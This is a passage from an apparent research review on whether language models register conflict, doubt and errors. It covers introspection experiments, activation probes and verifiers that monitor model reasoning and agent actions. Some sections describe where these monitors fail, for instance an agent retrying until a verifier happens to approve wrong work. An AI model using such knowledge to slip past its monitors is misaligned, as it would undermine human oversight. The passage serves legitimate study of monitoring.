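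These errors show that the word competes with the colour for the answer, but not that anything in the model measures the competition, as a conflict monitor would have to. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides slightly more relevant evidence because it reports probabilities as well as answers. Six models did a text version of the flanker task almost perfectly when all the letters called for the same key, but got only about 40 to 60% right when the outer letters called for the other key. Even when they answered these conflict rows correctly, they gave the correct key a lower probability than on rows without conflict. A monitor could use that drop, but de Langis and colleagues point out that it may occur because the models have trouble working out which letter is in the centre.

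### Does one conflict prepare the model for the next?

People do better on a conflict trial if the previous trial was also a conflict trial. The usual explanation of this effect, called conflict adaptation, is that the first conflict recruits extra control, which is still in place when the second trial begins. On this explanation, something has to register the first conflict, so conflict adaptation is better evidence than interference alone that a system registers conflict.

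Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models that take images as well as text. Each image showed two colour words in coloured type, and the model had to name the two ink colours in order. Hu compared images in which both words clashed with their ink to images in which only the second did. The two words never shared a colour, so the model couldn't gain by carrying a colour over from the first word. In 12 models, the correct second colour had a higher probability when the first word also clashed. The exception, Qwen2.5 VL 72B, made no errors in any condition, so the task was probably too easy for it.

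Hu then looked for the mechanism in a smaller model, InternVL 3.5 4B, with a transcoder, a tool that breaks a layer's computation into many separate features. One group of features in layers 24 and 25 was more active on the second word if the first had also clashed. Hu set these features to zero and counted the errors on the second word:

| Images in which the second word clashes | Errors before | Errors after |
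|---|---|---|
| First word matches its ink | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| First word also clashes | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Errors hardly changed when the second word matched its ink. The model therefore needs these features to resolve a conflict, but they don't necessarily measure one. Removing a component that merely suppresses the written word would cause the same errors. The features' higher activity after a clash doesn't show that they measure conflict, because Hu selected them for that activity and found no clear description of what they respond to. Hu also raises another possible explanation for the behaviour, which is that the model may do better on the second word after a clash because it has a clearer idea of the task. A first word that clashes with its ink makes it obvious that the task is about ink, whereas a matching word leaves this open.

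### Scoring a conflict between two answers

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tried to measure conflict directly. They placed a false claim before questions that a model could answer. For example, they claimed that the capital of France is New York before asking for the capital. They call the model's internal representations of Paris and New York "beliefs", meaning only that these representations guide the answer.

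To find out how strongly a hidden state encodes Paris, they insert it into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. They repeat this at several layers of the second run. The state scores 1 if any continuation mentions Paris and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the layers of the original run gives the dominance $\phi(i,b)$ of belief $b$ at position $i$ in the model's reasoning. The conflict between two beliefs is then

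$$c(i,b_1,b_2) = \phi(i,b_1)\,\phi(i,b_2)\,\bigl(1-|\phi(i,b_1)-\phi(i,b_2)|\bigr)$$

The conflict is 0.25 if both dominances are 0.5, but 0.018 if they are 0.9 and 0.1. Like the conflict formula for the flanker network, this one multiplies two activations, but its last factor lowers the score further when one belief is much more dominant than the other. The score for a whole answer is the average over its positions.

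Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how often Llama 3.3 70B adopted a user's false claims on 300 questions, under two instructions. When told to treat the user's claims as authoritative in case of conflict, Llama adopted the false claim in 39% of the cases with the least conflict and 53% of those with the most. When told to trust its own knowledge, the rate fell from 11% to 7% between the same two groups. Llama therefore followed each instruction more closely when the conflict was greater. This is consistent with conflict serving as a cue to apply the instruction, whereas greater suggestibility alone should have raised both rates.

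This suggests that the model uses the signal, but a correlation can't establish that. Llama wrote out its reasoning before answering. A passage that discusses both cities at length would raise the conflict score, and the model might return to the instruction in that same passage. The drop from 11% to 7% is also small.

The evidence that the signal exists is stronger. In 64% of the cases where a model rejected the false claim, its hidden states had strongly encoded the false answer at some stage, although the final output probabilities showed no trace of it. A monitor that reads activations during the reasoning can therefore detect a conflict that no longer appears in the answer.

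### Reporting a direction in activation space

In neurofeedback, people learn to regulate their own brain activity by trying to change a displayed score computed from a recording of it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to language models. The researchers choose a direction in activation space and score each sentence by where the model's activations fall along it, much as a simple probe would. They then label each sentence according to whether its score is high or low. The model sees a list of labeled sentences, without being told what the labels mean, and has to label a new one. To do this by introspection, it would have to detect where its own activations fall along the chosen direction.

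The sentences described moral and immoral acts. One direction, the moral direction, best separated the two kinds. Others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Llama 3.1 8B learned to report the moral direction quickly and well. It did worse on the principal components, and worst on those along which its activations varied least. Its reports were also much less accurate than those of an ideal observer with full access to the activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that the reportable directions span a space with far fewer dimensions than the activation space.

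But the model may be guessing the label from the sentence without consulting its activations at all, as anyone could with "I told my baby I hated her when she cried." Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by shuffling the moral labels before fitting the direction. The new direction was still a property of the activations but no longer matched any meaning, and the model's accuracy fell nearly to that of always guessing the more common label. For the principal components, they trained simple classifiers on the token embeddings, the numbers that represent the text before the first layer processes it. These classifiers did at least as well as the model. The small reportable space could therefore just be the set of directions that correspond to something visible in the sentence.

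Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues ran a similar test in which models had to report whether the dominance of a belief was low, medium or high. Gemma 3 27B and Llama scored between 42% and 54%, where guessing gives 33%. Singh and colleagues matched or beat these scores with classifiers given only two names, such as France and Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues have a partial answer in an experiment where they injected a hidden state encoding the false answer into Gemma and left the text unchanged. The share of "high" reports for that answer rose from 17% to 47%. The reports therefore depend on the activations, but so does everything else a language model writes, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that ordinary processing of the altered content could explain the shift.

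These designs lack privileged access, where the model can get at the quantity through its internal states but an outsider who sees only the text can't work it out. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) built it into a test of control in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. Their models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score computed from their activations by an undisclosed rule. In the sentiment test, the activations drifted in the same direction whether the feedback rewarded the drift, penalised it or was random. Some settings showed significant control, but the effects were small and varied between models and datasets. These results are only indirect evidence about reporting, since changing a state on purpose is harder than describing it.

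### Signals that the model does not report

Another way to guarantee privileged access is to alter the activations directly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by adding a vector for a concept to the model's activations, then asking the model whether it detects an injected "thought". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20% of such injections, with almost no false alarms.

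Singh and colleagues added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which could both detect real injections, often reported an injection here too. They may be reacting to anything unusual. A general alarm for odd internal states could still be useful as an error monitor, but it would not mean that the model knows what is going on inside it.

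A model can also carry a signal without reporting it, so its denial is poor evidence that there is no signal. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations at one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one. Early in the model's training, a probe located the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of base training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that denied the injection, although a detection signal was clear in its inner layers before fading in the last ones. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

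A successful probe is also weak evidence that a model registers conflict, since information can be present in activations simply because nothing has removed it. Rubin and colleagues' probe found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights.

### Acting on doubt

Doubt about an answer is easier to measure than conflict because the model assigns the answer a probability. Hou and colleagues compared these probabilities with the confidence that models stated in words. In 41 models, the probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76, slightly better than people's confidence ratings. Stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the same questions, so it left out most of the information about correctness that the probabilities contained.

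Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, provide the best evidence that models use their own confidence without an added monitor. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence from its output probabilities. Then they repeated the questions with an extra option to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would abstain on in the second. An increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty or wording. GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Three other models behaved similarly, but Kumaran and colleagues left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

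They also took the average difference in Gemma 3 27B's activations between questions with high and low confidence, and added it to or subtracted it from the activations on new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards doubt and 7.0% with the strongest push towards confidence. This effect is large, but the difference they added may partly encode the choice to abstain instead of the doubt behind it, because they had sorted the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and that of abstaining. The first-round confidence doesn't have this problem, because GPT-4o gave those answers before abstaining was an option.

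Other models show much less sign of acting on doubt. Hou and colleagues asked models to bet on their answers, and 37 of the 54 always placed the same bet. Gemma 3 27B was right 86.7% of the time on this task but always bet low. But when the researchers relabelled the bets A and B and swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models nearly always picked the same letter, whichever bet it stood for. Their constant bets are better evidence of a preference for certain labels than of a lack of doubt.

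Cacioli gave 20 models 524 questions in six areas and, in five of those areas, compared how often each model withdrew wrong answers and right ones. Eight models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones by an average of at least 15 percentage points, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 39 points. Five models, four of them Gemini models, kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew at least 91% of its answers, though almost all of them were correct. Accuracy and selective withdrawal appear unrelated, with a correlation of 0.16, although Cacioli describes the two rankings as largely inverted. The groups are also fragile, because each model answered each question only once and moving the cut-offs by 5 points reclassifies about half the models.

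In the sixth area, models chose before answering whether to go ahead, ask for a hint or decline. A correct answer earned full credit, a correct answer with a hint earned half, and declining earned a quarter, so going ahead was the best choice whenever the model had a better than even chance of being right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went ahead on 98.6% of the questions and averaged 0.91 points per question. Cacioli takes the high rate of going ahead as a sign that Sonnet monitors its answers without regulating its approach, but the scoring suggests a simpler explanation, which is that Sonnet had little reason to ask for help.

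The results on six trick questions in the learning area are harder to dismiss. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet on each. If their activations contained any trace of these errors, it did not affect their choices.

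## Can a probe on activations tell when a model is wrong?

A probe can look for signs of an error without relying on the model's own reports. Most of the research is on mathematics, where probes often separate right answers from wrong ones well, sometimes with an AUROC above 0.9. They do this partly by recognising hard problems, and a capable reader can find much of the same information in the text. Probes have also improved models' answers, mostly by choosing among several attempts, but the gains are usually small.

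### How to build a probe

The method grew out of work on true and false statements. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) describes an early example from 2023, in which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using the activations each statement produced in a language model. Around the same time, Collin Burns and colleagues showed that this can work without labels. Their method searches for a direction in activation space that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation.

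An error probe applies the same idea to the model's own answers. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, followed a typical recipe. They gave each model 100 problems from MATH-500, a collection of competition-style mathematics problems, and asked it to reason step by step. An attempt got the label 1 if its final answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. They ran the finished text through the model, saved the activations of the last token at several layers, and rescaled each number to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. For each layer, they then fitted

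$$p(\text{error} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b)$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations. Fitting means finding the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr] + \frac{1}{2C}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the label of attempt $i$ and $p_i$ the probe's error probability for it. The first part grows when the probe gives a low probability to what actually happened. The second part penalises large weights, which would make it easier for the probe to fit accidents of the training set. A smaller $C$ makes the penalty stricter.

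Suppose a layer had only three numbers per token. A wrong attempt has the activations (2, 0, 1) and a right one has (0, 1, 1). All weights start at zero, so both attempts get an error probability of 0.5. A training step moves the weights by each attempt's activations, multiplied by the gap between its label and its probability:

$$0.5 \times (2, 0, 1) - 0.5 \times (0, 1, 1) = (1, -0.5, 0)$$

The offset stays at zero because the two corrections to it cancel out. The third weight also stays at zero, since the third activation was the same in both attempts. The wrong attempt now scores $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ and the right one $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.38$. A new attempt with activations (1.5, 0.5, 3) gets $\sigma(1.5 - 0.25) = 0.78$, so the probe classifies it as probably wrong. Further steps would push the two training scores towards 1 and 0 until the penalty on large weights balanced the improvement.

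Real activations are much longer lists, with 3,584 numbers per token in Qwen2.5 7B. When there are more numbers than training examples, a probe can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even random ones, so its score is meaningful only on problems it wasn't trained on. Yuan and colleagues split their 100 problems into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. They kept the layer with the best average AUROC. For five of their nine models, they also tested the finished probe on 200 new problems.

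### Results on mathematics problems

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65% | 0.76 | – |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 53% | 0.96 | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 33% | 0.98 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.94 | – |
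| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 76% | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The probe scores above 0.9 in cross-validation on five models, but Yuan and colleagues tested only two of those five on new problems. The score held for the 3B model but fell to 0.72 for the 1.5B model. The result for the largest model, at 72B, is odd because that model solved only about half as many problems as the 7B model from the same family. Reasoning was limited to 512 tokens, so if many of the 72B model's attempts were cut off, the probe could have scored well just by recognising unfinished text.

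The 3B model is the clearest case for reading activations. Its probe reached 0.95, compared with 0.82 for sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed. The model's stated confidence was nearly useless for spotting errors, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for right answers and 4.55 for wrong ones. One problem asked how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. The model multiplied the daily total of 260 litres by 30 instead of 7 and rated its confidence at 5, but the probe gave an error probability of 0.93.

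The signal also appears early. On a subset of 89 attempts, a probe given only the activations from the first reasoning step reached 0.79, nearly matching the 0.80 it reached with the whole attempt. A simple classifier that counts the words in the first step reached 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model conceals its awareness of the error. But a classifier that counts words cannot follow a calculation, so it could miss a mistake that is visible in the text. In the milk problem, anyone who checks the multiplication would find the mistake.

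### Hard problems and bad attempts

Yuan and colleagues tested whether their probe did more than recognise hard problems by generating five attempts at each of 50 problems and comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong attempts. They report the difference in probe scores as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.55 for the 3B model, 0.63 for the 7B, 0.69 for Llama and 0.13 for the 14B. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a $d$ of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, and 0.13 to about 0.54. The 3B probe is therefore much better at predicting which problems the model will fail on than at telling right from wrong attempts at the same problem. For the DeepSeek model the difference was reversed, though with only 14 problems this could easily be chance.

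*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested this more carefully on logic puzzles. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for each token. Kirin's earlier tests had used the text up to the final-answer line, but an audit showed that in 56% of the usable attempts, the model had already stated the correct conclusion by then. The new test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded attempts in which the model had already stated an answer. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the model's own token probabilities.

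On a further 1,164 questions, these token probabilities combined with simple facts about each question predicted success about as well as the probe did. But when Kirin compared a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. This is good evidence that the probe detects a signal about the attempt itself, although with only 73 pairs, the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points either way. The same comparison was inconclusive on school mathematics problems and on a second version of the model.

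Even a probe that detects bad attempts may miss the ones where a warning would be most useful. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) took wrong attempts by two Qwen3 models, cut them off at successive steps and let the model continue several times from each cut. An attempt became unrecoverable at the step after which almost no continuation succeeded. In the 8B model, the probe missed 81% of the attempts that became unrecoverable partway through, compared with 47% of those that stayed recoverable to the end. These rates depend on the threshold, since the probe raised an alarm only when its estimated probability of an error was above 50%.

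The probes were also poor at locating the fatal step. No individual probe beat a rule that always guessed a late step based only on the length of the attempt. Subhnil and colleagues trained one probe on the 4B model specifically to find the fatal step, and it did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. An agent therefore needs more than a single error score to return to the last good step.

### What the text already gives away

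A probe's value also depends on how much it adds to information available without it. Yuan and colleagues' word-based classifier scored 0.59, which makes the probe's contribution look large, but the probe adds less when compared with better text classifiers. Subhnil and colleagues used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, and reached AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77 on their two models, compared with 0.81 on both for their probe. Kirin fine-tuned a language model to predict success from the same early tokens, and it did about as well as the probe.

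Li and colleagues measured most directly how much a probe adds. They trained separate classifiers on the form of the answer, its wording, the prompt and several other sources, including the probabilities of the generated tokens and the agreement between repeated samples. They combined the classifiers' scores into a single detector, then added a probe's score and measured how much the AUROC rose. In one task, the models had to name the catalogue identifier of a software weakness or attack technique, and an error was an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task was a multiple-choice test about cybersecurity.

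| Task and model | Detector without activations | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Identifiers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

On the identifier task, a detector using activations alone scores very well, but adding activations to the other signals improves detection very little. The detector without activations was already close to perfect, partly because the identifier itself is so informative. A classifier that used only the identifier reached 0.98 for Qwen. Li and colleagues also rewrote each identifier as a statement that it exists and probed the activations for that statement, which raised Qwen's gain to 0.004. The gains on the multiple-choice test are larger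 and hard to dismiss, since Llama's activations alone did better than the combined detector without activations.

The gain from adding activations depends on how good the text classifier is. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers. The gain was 0.060 when the text input contained only the chosen option and 0.039 when it also included the explanation, although the combined detector performed almost equally well in both cases. A large gain can therefore mean that the text classifier was weak. Most studies of probes report only a stand-alone AUROC or compare the probe with a single simple alternative, so they probably overstate what activations add.

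### Why read activations at all?

There is a mathematical reason to expect small gains. A model with fixed weights computes its activations from the text in front of it, so the same text always produces the same activations, apart from tiny numerical differences. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states the consequence. If $O$ is all the text the model has processed, $A$ its activations and $Y$ the label to predict, then

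$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Once the text is known, the activations reveal nothing more about whether the answer is wrong. An ideal reader of the text could run the same computation and apply the same probe, so it would do at least as well. On this argument, the gains that Li and colleagues found show what their text classifiers failed to extract.

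The argument holds only if the monitor has all the text that the model had. If a product hides the model's reasoning or system instructions from the monitor, the activations can contain information that the monitor's text lacks. The argument also assumes unlimited computing power and a perfect method for using the text. The product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them can be very hard, so it helps to be given them. Activations similarly contain results that a text monitor would have to compute.

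Probes use little compute and run quickly. Gao found that recording activations from one layer of a 7B model added no measurable delay to a single request and less than 0.1% to requests in batches of eight.

Probes can also be easier to train. Yuan and colleagues' 3B probe was about as accurate with 20 training problems as with 100. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) compared small verifiers with 2 to 4 million parameters on grade-school problems. In distinguishing right from wrong attempts at the same problem, the verifiers reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.72 with activations and only 0.52 with text. The text verifier had to learn language from scratch, whereas the activations came from a model already trained on it. Kirin's fine-tuned language model had also been trained on language already, which would explain why it did about as well as the probe.

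Gao also tested whether the probe could recognise prompts about high-stakes situations. With thresholds set for at most 5% false alarms, a word-based classifier caught 38% of these prompts, and adding activations raised this to 64%. When Gao moved to agents with tools, adding activations to a stronger text detector did not reliably improve it.

### Four failed attempts at correction

A probe that can detect an error might also help fix it. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of doing this with the 3B and 7B models.

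They began with steering, which changes the activations while the model writes. They took the direction of the probe's weights, $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$, and subtracted it from the activations:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha(\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}})\hat{\mathbf{w}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the activations' component along that direction, and larger values reverse it. The best setting raised the 7B model's accuracy from 60% to 64% but lowered the 3B model's from 53% to 47%.

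They also sampled up to 12 attempts per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. With 12 attempts, the 3B model reached 62% accuracy this way, compared with 75% for taking the most common answer. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, so selecting by error score often missed an available correct answer.

Asking the models to review their solutions lowered both models' accuracy by 3 percentage points. When Yuan and colleagues asked for a revision only if the answer was actually wrong, as a perfect detector would, accuracy rose by just 1 point. The models could rarely fix their errors even then, so the probe was not the main obstacle here.

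The last method tried was patching, which copies activations from a correct attempt into a new attempt at the same problem. A full replacement lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal mix of old and new activations lowered it to zero. Subtracting the error direction on the same problems raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. That gain is probably only two problems out of 15, since all the 7B percentages in this test are multiples of one fifteenth.

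Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, meaning it can detect errors but can't be used to fix them. Their experiments don't establish this. Choosing among finished attempts never changes the activations, so its failure isn't evidence about causes. The collapse after patching shows that the mixture disrupted the model, which could happen whether or not the error signal is causal. Transplanted activations can help under other conditions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied activations from step-by-step reasoning into runs where the model had to answer immediately. On average, 17% of the copied states in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen2.5 7B led to the right answer.

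Changing a model's confidence can also change its behaviour without improving its knowledge. Gemma answered far fewer questions when Kumaran and colleagues steered it towards doubt, and far more when they steered it towards confidence. Of the questions it answered, it got 59% right with the strongest push towards doubt and 54% with the strongest push towards confidence. A signal like this may help an agent decide when to stop and ask, even if it can't supply the missing answer.

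Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found a similar gap in medicine. Qwen2.5 7B had to recognise which of 400 patient messages described a hazard. Its answers caught 45% of the hazards, while a probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.98. The best steering method corrected 24% of the missed hazards but reversed 6% of the correct detections. However, the probe could have relied on who wrote each message, because doctors had written 132 of the 144 hazard cases for the study, while most of the harmless messages came from real patients. Telling these two sources apart would by itself give an AUROC of about 0.83. The gap between what the activations contain and what the model uses may therefore be smaller than it looks.

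### When probe signals improve answers

Several studies have had more success in choosing among attempts. The way they train their probes may be part of the reason. Yuan and colleagues trained theirs on one attempt per problem, which rewards the probe for recognising hard problems. A score for difficulty is useless for choosing among attempts at the same problem. Li and Zhu sampled 64 attempts per problem and trained their verifier to rank right attempts above wrong ones at the same problem. For every pair of a right attempt $i$ and a wrong attempt $j$, with scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, the training objective adds a penalty of

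$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

The penalty shrinks as the correct attempt's lead in score grows. On grade-school problems, a verifier trained with this objective chose correctly 85.9% of the time, compared with 83.9% when Li and Zhu trained the same verifier to judge each attempt on its own.

In nearly all settings, Li and Zhu's verifier also outperformed a text-based one with about 25 times as many parameters. They also compared it with simple scores that take little or no extra computation, such as the text's probability or length, choosing the best score for each model and data set. The verifier won in 12 of 16 cases, but never by more than 2.4 percentage points. A verifier with 7 billion parameters was better on the hardest problems, though it needed roughly 100,000 times as much computation per attempt.

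A probe can also guide an answer while the model is still writing it. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) used beam search, which keeps the five best partial solutions, samples five continuations of each, and keeps the best five again. Guided by the best probe, Qwen3 8B solved 76.6% of problems on average over seven data sets, compared with 71.6% for the better of two text-based verifiers that were at least 750 times larger than the probe. When the probes instead chose among finished attempts, the best one averaged 62.8% over eight data sets. A single attempt averaged 59.8% and a perfect choice would have averaged 72.1%, so the probe captured about a quarter of the possible gain. In a smaller model that reasons at length before answering, the probe improved accuracy from 52.8% to 60.6%, but so did choosing by the probability of the text.

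Majority voting, which takes the most common answer, also needs no probe, and probes don't consistently beat it. *CLUE* (2025) describes a method that ranks 64 attempts by their activations and takes a vote among the top 16. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the method raised a small model's score from 56.7% to 70.0%, a difference of four problems, since AIME has only 30 a year. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), choosing the attempt with the highest probe score was slightly better than voting on two sets of factual questions and slightly worse on two others.

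Correcting individual steps has worked on a narrow task, arithmetic. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained one probe to read the first digit of the sum that Gemma 2 2B was about to write and another to read the first digit of the correct sum. A disagreement between the two signals an error, much like the human brain's comparison of an action with its goal. A probe built to find the digits along a line failed, because the model represents them in a circle. Other probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model would get a three-digit addition right. On word problems, Sun and colleagues asked the model to redo only the steps that the probe flagged. This corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps and spoiled none of the right ones, avoiding the damage that Yuan and colleagues saw when they asked for every answer to be revised.

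The largest improvement comes from training the model with probes. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, addresses false factual claims in long answers by Gemma 3 12B. One probe finds the claims in the text and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and training rewards the model for high scores. These probes read the original model's activations for the new text, so the model being trained cannot earn a reward by changing its own activations. Scoring a correction this way costs about a ninetieth as much as using the larger language model that provided the labels.

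The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 13 percentage points of this reduction came from fixing the flagged claims, and another 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. The remaining 35 points came from inserting the corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made later claims more accurate.

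## How do verifiers and critique heads check an agent's work?

Verifiers and critique heads are models, or parts of models, trained specifically to judge work, whereas a probe reads what an existing model already computes. This approach is best established in mathematics, where answer keys and proof checkers supply reliable training labels. It is harder to tell whether an agent's individual actions are right, so verifiers for agents are newer and are supported by less evidence.

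### Scoring a finished answer

An outcome verifier learns from whether a solution's final answer was right. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built an influential early one in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They commissioned 8,500 school mathematics problems with written solutions and used about 7,500 of them for training. They trained a language model, the generator, on those solutions and had it write 100 new solutions to each training problem. Each new solution got the label 1 if its final answer was right and 0 otherwise, which produced about 750,000 labelled examples without further human work.

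The verifier started as a copy of the generator. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one special token in its vocabulary and used the model's raw score for that token, $\ell_t$, to make a prediction after each token $t$ of a solution:

$$v_t = g\,\ell_t + b$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are learned numbers. Training minimised both the squared error $(v_t - y)^2$, where $y$ is the solution's label, and the usual next-token prediction error.

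Every token in a solution gets the same label, even those written before the first mistake. From these labels, the verifier learns to estimate, at each token, the chance that the solution will turn out right. Suppose that 100 solutions begin with the same line and 30 of them end with the right answer. The score $v$ that minimises the total squared error, $30(1-v)^2 + 70v^2$, is 0.3, the share that succeed. In one of the published examples, the score fell after the solution gave a total of $64 where the amounts added up to $88.

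For a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the system returns the one the verifier scores highest. With this method, a generator with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that answered without a verifier. The advantage disappeared when there were few training problems.

A solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning gets the label 1, so the verifier also learns to approve some bad reasoning. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that verifiers often rely on coarse cues. Accuracy rose as the verifier got more solutions to choose from, up to about 400, and then fell. A larger pool contains more wrong solutions that happen to score well. An agent that keeps retrying until its monitor approves also risks submitting wrong work that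 the monitor happens to approve.

### Scoring each step

A process verifier learns from labels on individual steps. In the milk problem from the probe experiments, the model got the daily total right and then multiplied it by the wrong number of days. An outcome label marks the whole solution as wrong, while step labels mark the first calculation as right and the second as wrong.

Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made this approach prominent in 2023. They had people check every reasoning step in the training solutions, and the resulting verifier improved performance by about 8% compared with training on outcome labels, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). *TextualVerifier* (2025) reports the OpenAI verifier's accuracy as 78.2% on the MATH competition problems.

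*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) describes a common way to build such a verifier. A language model reads the question $Q$ and the steps so far, then predicts one of two special tokens, which stand for "error" and "no error". Training maximises the probability of the token that matches the label. The score of step $t$, and the score $R$ of a solution with $K$ steps, are then

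$$r_t = p(\text{no error} \mid Q, s_1, \dots, s_t), \qquad R = \prod_{t=1}^{K} r_t$$

Multiplying the scores penalises longer solutions. If every step scores 0.95, a solution with three steps gets 0.86, one with ten gets 0.60 and one with a hundred gets less than 0.01. This makes the product a poor alarm for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, even if the individual scores are good.

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several, including Math-Shepherd, which lets a model continue from a given step several times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. This label measures whether the model can still succeed rather than whether the step is correct, so a wrong step that the model usually repairs will score well, and a sound step in a problem that is too hard for the model will score badly. *LeanPRM* takes its labels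 from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier for ordinary mathematical prose.

Agents rarely have an equivalent of Lean. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the correctness of a single action is often unclear and has to be estimated from the task's outcome. It proposes replacing learned step scores with programmed checks, such as whether each operation's inputs and outputs have the declared type. These checks need no labels, but they cover only what somebody can specify in advance. For example, a type check would not catch a command that deletes the wrong folder, because the command's type is the same whichever folder it deletes.

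A critic can also judge an action by its effect. The critic in *ProCeedRL* (2026) receives the run so far, the latest action and the environment's response, and produces a whole-number score and a written critique. With the response, it can check what the action did, not just whether the command looked plausible. But the critic can't start until the action is over, so it can't prevent an irreversible deletion.

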